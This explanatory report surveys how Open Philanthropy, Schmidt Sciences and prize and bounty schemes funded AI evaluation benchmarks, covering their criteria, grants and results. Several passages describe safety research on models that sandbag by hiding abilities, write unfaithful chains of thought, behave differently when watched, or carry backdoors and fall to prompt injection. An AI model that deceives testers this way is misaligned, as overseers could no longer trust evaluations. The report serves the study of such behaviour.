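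The outcomes of several other awards are unconfirmed. The Center for Open Science's benchmark would be a harder test than CORE-Bench, where agents rerun existing code, because replicating a study usually means repeating it with new data. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* and *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* each list a project length of two years. Both awards date from July 2024, so the projects should have ended around mid-2026 unless they were extended, and their results may not have been published yet.

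The results of the Algorithmic Research Group's award are also unconfirmed. Harmony Intelligence is the grantee most likely to have released nothing publicly, because its reduced award would pay for little more than a prototype.

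## How did the criteria change in 2025?

Open Philanthropy opened a second call in February 2025 and would fund a new benchmark only if its tasks were directly relevant to a global catastrophic risk. The 2023 call had accepted tests of office work on the same terms as tests of hacking. Open Philanthropy defined a global catastrophic risk as a risk of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. The new call offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant and was due to close on 1 April 2025. It covered benchmarks, evaluation science and outside evaluators' access to AI companies' models, and Open Philanthropy expected most strong proposals to focus on one of these areas.

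The criteria changed partly because the first benchmarks became outdated quickly, with models matching people on parts of LAB-Bench within three months. Open Philanthropy also thought that existing tests covered only some of the dangers, and often at too low a level. LAB-Bench, for instance, includes questions about laboratory procedures and figures but doesn't directly test whether a model can help with a biology project from start to finish.

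### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

Open Philanthropy ideally wanted benchmarks that could rule a risk in, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Such a test has to be so hard, and so close to the real danger, that a harmless model would almost never pass. Some tests can only rule a risk out. A dangerous model would almost certainly pass them, so a failure is fairly strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but a pass means little because many harmless models pass too.

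Suppose a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a model could carry out a major cyberattack, and can choose between two tests with these invented pass rates:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 99% | 60% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 50% | 1% |
| Suspicion after a pass | 18% | 87% |
| Suspicion after a fail | 0.2% | 4% |

Passing a hard test is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than passing an easy one, but failing it is less reassuring. An easy test also stops being useful once ordinary models pass it. A company that has promised to pause training at some threshold of ability then has no test result that shows whether its model has crossed it.

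Luca Righetti of Open Philanthropy had argued that when models failed existing tests, people could be confident that they were safe, but when models passed, nobody could be sure that they were dangerous. In the same footnote, Open Philanthropy quoted the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review backed by governments, which warns that a model can be unsafe even if current risk evaluations find no problem. These views are hard to reconcile completely. Righetti's view holds best for a single ability that testers have tried hard to bring out, because a model may also fail a test when its agent program is poor.

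Open Philanthropy expected that confirming a risk would take more than a better benchmark. It thought testers would also need to get the strongest performance they could from models, keep testing them after release, and work closely with specialists in each type of risk, and that even this might not be enough. A university team with a grant to write tasks could do only part of this work.

One critic of the call argued that benchmarks such as Cybench support no conclusions relevant to a decision, and that AI companies' safety commitments are for show. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the companies were not the main audience, and that the tests are imperfect proxies that already feed into governance proposals and need to be harder before anyone relies on them. This is a large concession, since it means that the benchmarks from the first call could not support a major decision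 by themselves.

### What a new benchmark needed

Open Philanthropy wanted each benchmark to rest on a plausible threat model, which is an account of how a catastrophe would come about and what abilities it would require. It was particularly interested in four abilities:

- doing the work of top AI researchers and engineers, which could make AI progress too fast for society to adapt;
- quickly mastering unfamiliar settings with opponents in them, such as new games, cyberattacks or competition for money and other resources;
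- undermining human oversight, for example through persuasion, scheming or awareness of being in a test;
- carrying out cyberattacks across the whole "kill chain", meaning every stage from studying the target to doing the damage.

Biology isn't on the list, although FutureHouse had received the largest award under the first call for biology benchmarks. Applicants could still propose other abilities if they showed that a catastrophe would depend on them. Open Philanthropy also expected agents' skill at AI research to be an early indicator for other research, because AI research needs little physical work, gives quick feedback and has plenty of training data. These differences also make that skill weak evidence of biological risk, since an agent can write excellent machine-learning code and be unable to explain why a cell culture died.

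Only benchmarks for agents were eligible. The agent had to break a complex task into parts, pursue the goal over many steps and deal with surprises without human guidance. The restriction to agents excluded some work that Open Philanthropy admired, such as Lab-MM, which measures how much LLMs help novices with laboratory work.

Open Philanthropy still required construct validity, but it now preferred tasks that were bottlenecks or necessary difficult steps in a threat model. It preferred tests of cyberattack to tests of general programming, and tests of the hardest parts of an attack most of all. Teams could include smaller subtasks to distinguish between weak agents, but an agent had to work out the subtasks and link them together itself to earn a high score.

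The tasks also had to be hard enough to resist saturation. Open Philanthropy thought this would probably mean work that challenges world-class experts and takes them days or longer. Measuring human performance on such tasks is expensive. At an assumed $200 an hour, having three experts each attempt a 40-hour task would cost $24,000. Doing this for 20 tasks would cost $480,000, excluding the cost of writing them. This expense probably helps explain the higher maximum grant.

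Finally, teams had to follow good scientific practice. They were expected to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare scores on the private and public tasks. An agent that scores 80% on the public tasks and 55% on equally hard private ones was probably trained on some of the public answers. Teams also had to document the model, agent program, prompts and any other improvements they used.

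Open Philanthropy also encouraged teams to make their tasks work with Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's free software for running evaluations, though this was optional. Other optional features it favored were finely graded scores, chances for agents to get feedback and try again, and comparisons with both professionals and novices.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Consequential real-world tasks, including ordinary jobs | Abilities relevant to a global catastrophe |
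| System tested | Agents | Agents |
| Construct validity | Tasks resemble real work or real crimes | Preferably difficult, necessary steps in a threat model |
| Hardest tasks | At least one that takes a typical professional a few hours | Probably days of work for world-class experts |
| Continuous scale | One of the three priorities | Bonus |
| Private tasks | Not among the three priorities | Expected |
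| Human baseline | Not required | Bonus where relevant |
| Size of grant | $0.3 million to $3 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |

In 2025 the continuous scale became optional. This was a concession, because it risked the sudden jumps in scores that Open Philanthropy had wanted to avoid in 2023. Easier subtasks reduce that risk. The new criteria favour benchmarks that confirm a danger over those that forecast when it will arrive.

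### Why the accounting proposal would now fail

The invented proposal for 20 accounting tasks, which did well by the 2023 criteria, would fail mainly because it has no threat model. It is hard to see how an agent closing a company's quarterly books could lead to a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy did name real-world resource acquisition as one of the things a capable agent might do against opponents, but these tasks have no opponents, and bookkeeping is at most a general precursor of fraud. The team might argue that an agent outside human control would need money and that bookkeeping skill would help it embezzle some. To support that argument, they would need a different benchmark, perhaps one in which the agent tries to move money past a working audit department.

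Even the longest task, closing a quarter's books, seems too easy for the new standard of difficulty. It takes 24 hours, or three working days, but ordinary accountants do it four times a year, so it would hardly challenge the best in the world. The requirement for private tasks causes a smaller problem. If the team kept ten of its 20 tasks private, the standard error for an agent that passes half of the public ones would rise from about 11 points to 16, so the team would have to write more tasks.

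The proposal would easily meet the requirement to test agents. It also has good construct validity as a measure of accounting, but the 2025 call required benchmarks to measure a danger. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that an earlier grant helped fund, would face the same objection.

The accounting team might have had more success with the call's second area, where Open Philanthropy accepted studies of any ability if the findings could carry over to dangerous abilities. Because the tasks come in five lengths, the team could have studied whether results on the short tasks predict results on the long ones.

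### Predicting what better tools will add

Evaluations show what models can do today but are a poor guide to what they will do next, partly because developers can improve a finished model. They can write a better agent program for it, give it more tools, reword its instructions or fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples). A model that failed a risk benchmark in January might therefore pass it in June.

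The evidence on how much these changes add was mixed when the call opened. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) cited, found that fine-tuning improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, but that better agent programs made no statistically significant difference. METR, however, got much better results from o1-preview after changing its agent program. Both findings could be right, since a program may help one model and not another.

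*Evals projects I'd like to see*, a post by an Open Philanthropy staff member, proposes measuring these effects systematically. A team would give several models the same benchmark while varying one thing at a time, such as the hours spent on the agent program or the computing used per task. It would then fit a curve to the scores and, ideally, use it to predict the gains for the next model. A regulator could use a reliable curve to set a margin of safety. For example, if six months of better tooling typically adds 15 points, a model 10 points below a dangerous threshold is too close to it.

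A commenter worried that such research would also teach people how to make models more capable, and suggested studying how an old model's best results had improved as people found new techniques. The staff member liked this idea but thought only work on the newest models could show how high scores might go. They would be surprised if outside researchers sped up progress much this way, but said keeping the methods private might make sense. The old-model study seems the better place to start, because it is safer and the history of improvements already exists.

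Another suggestion deals with sandbagging, in which models hide what they can do. Researchers train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the hidden ability without it, for example by fine-tuning. Because they know what the model can do, they can see which methods recover all of its ability. An earlier experiment of this kind found that fine-tuning did this efficiently. The ability might be harder to recover from a model that learned to underperform on its own.

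Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. It cited *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which describes models' abilities with three underlying components, each of which grows by about the same amount with every doubling of the computing used. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to check whether this pattern held for the next generation of models, and to include the gains from tools and fine-tuning. It took several of its other questions from the UK AI Safety Institute's list of research priorities, so a government body was already likely to use the answers.

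### Checking a model without its weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. Outside testers have already complained of too little time and access, and they will find it harder to get the access they need as AI companies guard their weights more closely. The companies' own tests aren't a good alternative, because the companies have an incentive to play down the risks.

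Testers might get different levels of access, such as the ordinary API, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, permission to fine-tune the model, or the full weights. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to work out what level of access each kind of evaluation needs, and how much each level adds to the risk of theft.

It also wanted research on checking a model without seeing its weights. One method uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The company first publishes a code calculated from the weights, which it cannot later match to different weights. It then runs the tester's questions through the model and returns the answers with a proof that the original weights produced them. The tester can check the proof but learns nothing about the weights.

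A secure enclave does a similar job with hardware. The model and the questions go into a sealed part of a computer, and only agreed results come out, so the company need not see the questions and the tester need not see the weights. The chip can also produce a certificate of which software it ran. For a large model, this is likely to take much less computation than a proof, but everyone has to trust the chip.

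Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these methods needed significant breakthroughs before they could work for the largest models. Agents make the problem harder, because a proof about the model's calculations doesn't cover a web page the agent read or a program it ran. It also doesn't show that the company used a good agent program, so a company could truthfully prove a low score that a better agent program would have doubled.

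### Plenty of benchmark proposals, few of the others

A week before the deadline, the staff member reported that Open Philanthropy had received many strong benchmark proposals, but that there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in evaluation science and access. The staff member was most excited about access. The imbalance isn't surprising, since university teams know how to build and publish benchmarks, whereas work on access may need cryptographers, lawyers and cooperative AI companies. The first call had also funded many benchmarks, so experienced teams were ready to apply.

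Two awards under the 2025 call are confirmed, totaling $5,312,145, and there may be others. The larger went to Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, it provides $3,390,000 over three years for a benchmark that covers the full kill chain. Both the amount and the duration exceed what Open Philanthropy offered in 2023. CVE-Bench scores rose quickly, so over three years the team will probably need to release tasks in stages or keep making them harder.

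The other award, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, gives Tatsunori Hashimoto's team $1,922,145 over two years. Despite its title, it fits evaluation science better, because it funds measurement methods less sensitive to "style and scale". The description doesn't define these terms, but style is a known problem when people or LLMs grade written work, because a fluent answer can score higher than a correct one. Hashimoto's team had already encountered this problem in its study of research ideas.

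Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates both awards to June 2025. It is unconfirmed whether either has led to a published benchmark or method. Based on their stated lengths, the Stanford project should end around mid-2027 and the Berkeley project around mid-2028.

The largest grant for access seems to have come from outside the call. Also in June 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $10,943,400 over two years for the OpenMined Foundation to use secure enclaves and its own software, PySyft, in evaluations of the most advanced models. Good Ventures says the grant followed earlier support from September 2023 and doesn't credit the 2025 call. It is more than double the call's maximum and about twice the two confirmed awards combined. Open Philanthropy may therefore have found it easier to expand a grantee it already knew than to find new applicants.

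Daniel Kang, who led CVE-Bench, also received $615,000 over two years for work on zero-knowledge proofs through a separate Open Philanthropy call for work on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*. Together with his two awards for hacking benchmarks, this brings the total for projects he has led to at least $1.68 million.

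### What Coefficient Giving asked for next

Open Philanthropy confirmed on 14 April 2025 that it had stopped accepting applications, and invited anyone whose proposal met the criteria to submit it to the general call on AI governance. Evaluation work now had to compete with other approaches to governing AI, but applicants no longer had to wait for a special call on evaluations.

After its name change, Coefficient Giving advertised a governance call with a deadline of 25 January 2026. The version online in July 2026 covers six subject areas and includes model evaluations under technical AI governance. It also lets Coefficient Giving show strong applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, with the applicant's permission, as well as to Good Ventures. No later call devoted to evaluations is confirmed, so the 2025 criteria appear to be Coefficient Giving's most recent detailed guidance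 for people who want to build a risk benchmark.

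## What does Schmidt Sciences fund as evaluation science?

Schmidt Sciences pays mostly academic researchers to study how to test AI systems and how far to trust the results, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly paid for new tests. The Schmidt programme, formerly AI Safety Science, is now called Science of Trustworthy AI. It has run three funding rounds of its own.

| | First group | Reasoning models | Science of Trustworthy AI |
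|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced February 2025 | Opened March 2025 | Closed 17 May 2026 |
| Projects | 27 | 20 listed | None confirmed |
| Money per project | About $370,000 on average | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more |
| Length | — | 12 to 18 months | 1 to 3 years |

The average for the first group is the announced $10 million divided by 27. Schmidt Sciences later put the total at "more than $10 million", so the true average is slightly higher. The length of those projects is unconfirmed.

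Judging by their titles, about half of the first 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* concern testing or measurement, and only about four build a particular test or a place to run one. The rest are not evaluation science and include guardrails, defences against attacks on agents, and software verification.

### What was wrong with safety tests in 2024

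*SAFE-AI*, Schmidt Sciences' draft research agenda from September 2024, sets out the programme's criticisms of existing tests. It says that the scientific basis for creating a benchmark is rarely clear and that new models quickly surpass existing ones. It also says that companies set their thresholds by intuition, and gives Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as an example. A company that promises to act when a model passes half the tasks in a test usually cannot explain why the threshold is not 40% or 60%.

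Another complaint was contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Keeping exact copies out of the training data does not solve this, since a model can also benefit from paraphrased questions.

Results also generalised poorly from one model to another. Even a single family contains so many models that a finding about one of them is of limited use. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know whether researchers could test a small or openly available model and draw conclusions about a larger one. It cited the same research on scaling that Open Philanthropy cited five months later.

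Many testers use one LLM to grade another, as Xu and colleagues did for some of the work in TheAgentCompany. These graders have biases, and a model trained against one can learn to score higher without doing better work. Rankings based on which of two answers a judge prefers are cheaper, but each comparison yields only one bit of information about two complicated systems.

Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that would apply to large classes of models and outlast current models. It put most of its questions under basic research. A smaller category covered new benchmarks for weaknesses, such as inaccuracy, defamation and breaches of privacy, that kept LLMs out of fields like education and healthcare.

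Schmidt Sciences' exclusions were almost the reverse of Open Philanthropy's 2025 criteria. Without giving a reason, it declined to fund research on catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, hacking ability, and models that copy themselves or acquire resources. It also ruled out red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, because it considered this good engineering rather than basic science.

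### The first 27 projects

One of the first 27 projects is titled "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", so the staff did not apply these exclusions strictly. They may have valued the project for its testing methods or treated the draft agenda as a guide.

This project also has the clearest result. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, names Kang as the leader of one of the 27 projects, and his team thanked Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy in the CVE-Bench paper. CVE-Bench came out only a month after Schmidt Sciences announced the awards, so its grant probably paid for the last part of the work or for the later corrections.

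Scores on CVE-Bench then rose so quickly that the benchmark soon had one of the faults on the 2024 list, though Schmidt Sciences' funding came too late to change its design.

"Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" addresses how reliably agents complete tasks. Engineers use "five nines" for a system that works 99.999% of the time, or fails at most once in 100,000 attempts. Agents are a long way from this standard. In the accounting benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, for example, no model could solve more than a few of the tasks every time. Arvind Narayanan appears to lead the project, based on a copy of the programme page on the grant-search site Granted AI, which seems to list researchers in the same order as the project titles.

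Ordinary testing could hardly confirm that an agent had reached five nines (99.999% reliability). To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, since 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team paid about $1.84 an attempt, so the test would cost around $550,000, well above the average award in this group. A single failure would make the test longer. Any practical method has to estimate the rate of rare failures from more frequent events, such as near misses. The project's findings are unconfirmed.

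"BenchCraft" comes closest to evaluation science in the strict sense. Its full title describes a toolkit that people and AI use together to build valid and efficient benchmarks from measurement theory. Measurement theory includes the statistics that help examiners choose questions for school and psychological tests, keeping those that separate strong candidates from weak ones and dropping the rest. This could let AI testers use fewer questions and spend less. Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University and Susu Zhang of the University of Illinois seem to lead the project, and its results are unconfirmed.

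Two more projects concern contamination. One looks inside a model for signs that it has seen a test, and the other asks what should count as contamination. A model that solves a new algebra problem after practising on thousands of others has learned algebra, but one that has seen the same problem with different numbers may only have learned a template. The line between the two is not obvious, and drawing it too strictly would penalise models for learning.

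Open Philanthropy also funded many of the recipients. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists Kang, Narayanan, Karthik Narasimhan, Graham Neubig, Dawn Song and Tatsunori Hashimoto under this programme, and all six led benchmark or measurement awards from Open Philanthropy. Granted AI's copy adds Florian Tramèr. The two funders drew on a small field, even though one had excluded the other's main subject. The overlap makes it harder to credit a result to either funder.

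### Models that reason before they answer

In March 2025 Schmidt Sciences opened a call on reasoning models, which use extra computing after they receive a question. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, check them and may try several approaches before replying. Applicants had until 30 April to describe, in at most 500 words, the most critical safety problem or opportunity that these models had created. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) gives the criteria for the full proposals that followed, including novelty, the applicant's track record and the chance of real progress in safety.

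The call matters for evaluation because a chain of thought could give testers evidence that a score does not, such as a model's plan to copy from an answer key it had found. But this works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a question hints that the answer is B, a model may choose B because of the hint and then write a neat but unfaithful derivation that never mentions it. A tester who trusts the derivation will miss the shortcut and overrate the model's ability.

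Several of the 20 listed projects deal with this directly, including one on measuring faithfulness by running code. Another investigates "Hawthorne effects", named for people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. If models do the same, their behavior in safety tests may not match their behavior elsewhere.

The total for this round is unconfirmed. The 20 projects could have received up to $10 million together, at a maximum of $500,000 each. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports one award, $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan for a study of when and why LLMs reason towards a conclusion they already favour. If that amount is typical, the round cost about $6 million.

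### Construct validity and predictive validity

By 2026, Schmidt Sciences had named two properties it wanted in a test, construct validity and predictive validity. Both appear in its new research agenda, also published as *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*. Open Philanthropy had already required construct validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast how a system will behave in actual use. The 2024 agenda contains neither term, though Schmidt Sciences did ask that year how a benchmark's features relate to accurate predictions about a system's future behaviour.

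A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. In an invented example, a hospital wants an assistant to tell patients whether their medicines are safe to take together. Pharmacists write 500 questions, each with a patient's complete list of medicines. The test measures knowledge of drug interactions well. Pharmacists score far above other people, rewording the questions barely changes the scores, and models that do well on it also do well on other pharmacology exams.

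In use, however, 40% of patients forget to mention a medicine that matters. Model A answers immediately. Model B first asks what else the patient takes, which identifies the missing medicine in three out of four cases. In this example, a model working from an incomplete list is assumed to always give wrong advice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the pharmacists' test | 95% | 90% |
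| Patients whose complete list the model gets | 60% | 90% |
| Patients who get correct advice | 57% | 81% |

The hospital would choose Model A based on the test, and 43% of patients would get wrong advice instead of 19%. The questions are sound, but they test knowledge, which isn't what limits these assistants in practice.

The hospital may have measured the wrong construct, and a valid test of "giving safe advice to real patients" might have forecast the results. But the hospital could only have learned which construct mattered by comparing test scores with what happened to patients. Predictive validity adds this comparison. It needs data from real use of several models, and developers may have replaced all of them by the time the data arrive.

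There are no such data for the worst risks, so researchers have to find a harmless substitute. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, another American funder, gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues for a study of this kind, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The team plans to recruit about 150 biology students and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory procedures with either a leading AI model or a web search. A partner company, Signature Science, will then score each procedure and try to carry it out without knowing which group wrote it, using only harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

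The study would measure what people can do with a model far better than a question-and-answer benchmark could, but it may not show whether higher benchmark scores go with better laboratory work. Researchers need several models with different scores to test that, and a study of a single model would show only how much that model helps. Trained biology students may also benefit more, or less, than the untrained people whom many worry about.

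The 2026 agenda includes a third property, robustness under optimisation pressure, which means that a score stays informative after developers start training towards it. Schmidt Sciences also wanted to know what evidence would justify relying on a test in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and what would prove that reliance wrong. It also suggested building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, which can be used to check tests because a test that misses a model known to be deceptive is unlikely to catch one that nobody suspects.

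### The 2026 request

The request offered two tiers of funding for projects of one to three years. Tier 1 grants went up to $1 million, and Tier 2 grants ranged from $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals that would change what the field believes is possible. It applied the same criteria to both tiers but set a higher bar for Tier 2, where it gave priority to projects that were a main focus of the lead researcher. It preferred collaborations between several laboratories.

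Proposals had to serve one of three aims:

- to describe and forecast misalignment, in which a system pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- to develop measurements that generalise, and ways of changing what models learn;
- to oversee systems that surpass their human supervisors, and to deal with risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

Only the second aim is mainly about evaluation, so evaluation researchers now compete for this money with those studying how training shapes models and how people can supervise them. The scope has also moved towards Open Philanthropy's concerns. In 2024 Schmidt Sciences excluded new methods for making AI safer, but by 2026 one of its aims included them. Its research questions now cover deception, collusion between agents, and groups of agents that together acquire dangerous abilities no single agent has.

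According to Schmidt Sciences, a common reason proposals fail is that they offer a tool, benchmark or evaluation without a credible argument for its validity. Other common reasons are a lack of focus, vague plans to "explore" a subject, and failure to state what anyone would learn if the project did not work.

Applications were due on 17 May 2026, and applicants were to hear the decision that summer. The awards are unconfirmed, and in September the programme page still listed only the two earlier groups.

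### Computing, model access and engineers

The programme gives researchers computing resources and other support as well as money. For the first two rounds, the Center for AI Safety provided time on its high-performance computers, and OpenAI provided API credits. The awardees also meet once a year with each other, other funders and safety researchers from AI companies. For 2026, applicants could request money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Schmidt Sciences also promised credits from several model providers and help from software engineers at the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, another of its programmes.

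This help is valuable to small projects. One round of tests for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, more than a tenth of the average first-group award. University laboratories also rarely have the computers needed to study large models closely.

The two forms of access suit different research. With API credits, a team can send questions to a company's best model and read the answers, but cannot see its weights. A team that wants to look inside a model, for example to detect contamination, has to run an openly available one on the programme's computers. The 2024 agenda left open whether findings from open models also hold for the leading commercial ones.

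The credits also make the research depend partly on the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI was the only provider named in 2025, although Schmidt Sciences was seeking other partners and encouraged applicants to cover the full range of reasoning models. Researchers with free credits for one company's models will tend to test those models most. Schmidt Sciences disclosed that Zico Kolter, one of the first recipients, sits on OpenAI's board. It did not mention any conditions on what recipients may publish. A company benefits from learning about its models' faults early, but it could also stop supplying the credits.

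Schmidt Sciences' ties to AI developers have since grown closer. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences and others, for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting agents.

### How the criteria differ from Open Philanthropy's

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
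|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Dangerous abilities | Misalignment and how to measure and control it |
| What a new test must have | Hard tasks drawn from a plausible threat model | An argument that scores are valid and predict behaviour |
| Typical fault that sinks a proposal | No link to a global catastrophe | No evidence that the score means anything |
| Largest grant | $5 million | $5 million or more |

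Schmidt Sciences concentrated on whether a test's results could be trusted, while Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether the test covered the right danger. Trustworthiness is the harder standard to meet, and few teams from the 2023 call compared their scores with outcomes outside the test. Nadgir and colleagues came closest, by timing people who reproduced published research with and without an agent.

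Strictly requiring predictive evidence could rule out an early test of a new danger because nobody has had time to collect data, and a rough warning may be better than none. The requirement is easiest to meet for ordinary harms such as bad medical advice, the kind of harm Schmidt Sciences wanted benchmarks for in 2024. It is much harder to meet for the deceptive or superhuman systems that dominate the 2026 agenda, because nobody can yet observe how they behave in use. For those systems, controlled experiments with model organisms are probably the best evidence available.

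The hypothetical proposal for 20 accounting tasks, which met Open Philanthropy's criteria in 2023 but not in 2025, might have fit Schmidt Sciences' smaller category in 2024. Schmidt Sciences wanted to measure weaknesses that included accuracy and reliability, though its examples came from education and healthcare. In 2026 the task list alone would not be competitive. The team would have to show that agents with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real firms' books, perhaps by having accountants check a sample of the agents' work for several months. The proposal would also need a connection to misalignment, such as testing whether an agent under pressure to balance the accounts hides a discrepancy instead of reporting it.

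## How do prizes and pooled funds pay for benchmarks?

Besides its research grants, Schmidt Sciences paid for SafeBench, a competition in which the Center for AI Safety awarded $250,000 to eight finished benchmarks. Prizes are one way to fund benchmark builders without a foundation picking a project and paying for it in advance. Some organisations pay outsiders for single questions or tasks. Others pool money from several donors or regrant it, so donors rely on other people to choose the recipients. Some of this money comes from AI companies.

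### Prizes for finished benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety accepted entries to SafeBench from 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025. Benchmarks could not have been released before the opening date and had to fit one of four categories: robustness to attacks and unusual conditions, monitoring for misuse and unexpected behaviour, alignment with human values, and uses of machine learning against wider risks. They had to separate safety clearly from general capability, so that working towards a higher score would not simply make models more powerful. Entrants also had to publish their code and data, though the organisers would consider exceptions for dangerous abilities.

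The judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of AI2050 and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They assessed nearly 100 entries on how clearly each one assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy its measurements were to evaluate, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which also listed the winners.

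| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill, using contest exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist instructions that attackers hide in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Attacks on real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that accept images |
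| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for spotting a deceptive model from its internal workings |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting errors in biology procedures |

None of this money paid for building the benchmarks, because the teams had to finish them first. Cybench had been public for eight months when the winners were announced. AgentDojo had already been presented at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Invariant Labs, which developed the benchmark with ETH Zürich. Cybench and CVE-Bench also received grant funding.

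The competition may still have prompted some teams to start work, since they had 11 months before the deadline. But $250,000 across nearly 100 entries averages about $2,500 each. At $25 an hour, that pays for about 100 hours of work, at most a tenth of the hours Mind2Web 2 took.

The judges came from the same small field as the entrants. Kolter and Li were among the first researchers in Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, as was Daniel Kang, whose team made CVE-Bench. It is unconfirmed whether any judge recused themselves from judging a particular entry.

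Entrants also depend on the sponsor still having the money when the contest ends. The Center for AI Safety announced an earlier competition for benchmark ideas and papers, with $100,000 to $500,000 in total prizes and entries open until August 2023. A commenter on the announcement, who had no part in the decision, later wrote that the organisers had cancelled it, probably because they lost the funding.

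The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers, who included Najoung Kim, later a leader of the Boston University benchmark project, said the money came from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They received over 80 entries, judged none worthy of the grand prize and awarded 11 third prizes, so most of the pool never had to be paid out. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few weeks after the contest closed. Open Philanthropy recommended $49,500 to the nonprofit FAR AI to support the prize, but it is unconfirmed whether this replaced money that the Future Fund had promised. *Inverse Scaling*, a research paper, is based on the 11 winning datasets.

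### Payment per question

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They invited experts to write questions in Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), which offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Contributors therefore won money for at most 550 of the 2,500 questions. They could also become co-authors of the paper, which may have mattered more than $500 to many academics. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions took part.

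The company Scale AI funded the prizes, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, which almost certainly apply to this contest although they do not name it. No foundation was named as a sponsor. Organisers from both bodies judged the questions, and Scale AI's employees and contractors could not win.

The organisers considered only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. This rule makes the exam hard, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 190 sound ones remain. The models will almost never match a wrong key, so nearly all 50 faulty questions remain too, and their share rises from 5% to about 21% unless reviewers catch them. The organisers later paid people to report faults in the exam, under a scheme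 that closed on 21 March 2025, according to Scale AI.

Open Philanthropy would not have funded this exam under its 2023 call, which excluded question-and-answer tests of a model on its own.

### Payment per task

METR bought complete tasks for AI agents. It paid at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to do the task, three times the cost of hiring someone at $100 an hour. A ten-hour task earned its writer about $3,000, or up to $4,500 if it was unusual, easy to run and relevant to a threat. METR did not count time waiting for a computer, and it could pay less for repetitive steps or steps without evidence that they worked. It had paid out over $100,000, enough for about 333 hours of tasks at the base rate.

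Paying by the hour of human work rewards long tasks, which benchmarks most often lack. METR also tried to protect the tasks from contamination by telling writers, in its *Introduction* to the scheme, to keep their work off the public web and turn off ChatGPT's history while they worked.

The 20 accounting tasks from the invented proposal would take an expert 145 hours, so METR's base rate for them would be $43,500, about a seventh of the smallest grant in the 2023 call. The bounty's full cost would be higher, because METR also paid its own staff to check submissions, run the models and publish the results, and a grant has to cover most of that work. METR was also looking for tasks related to dangerous abilities, and might have rejected most of the accounting tasks.

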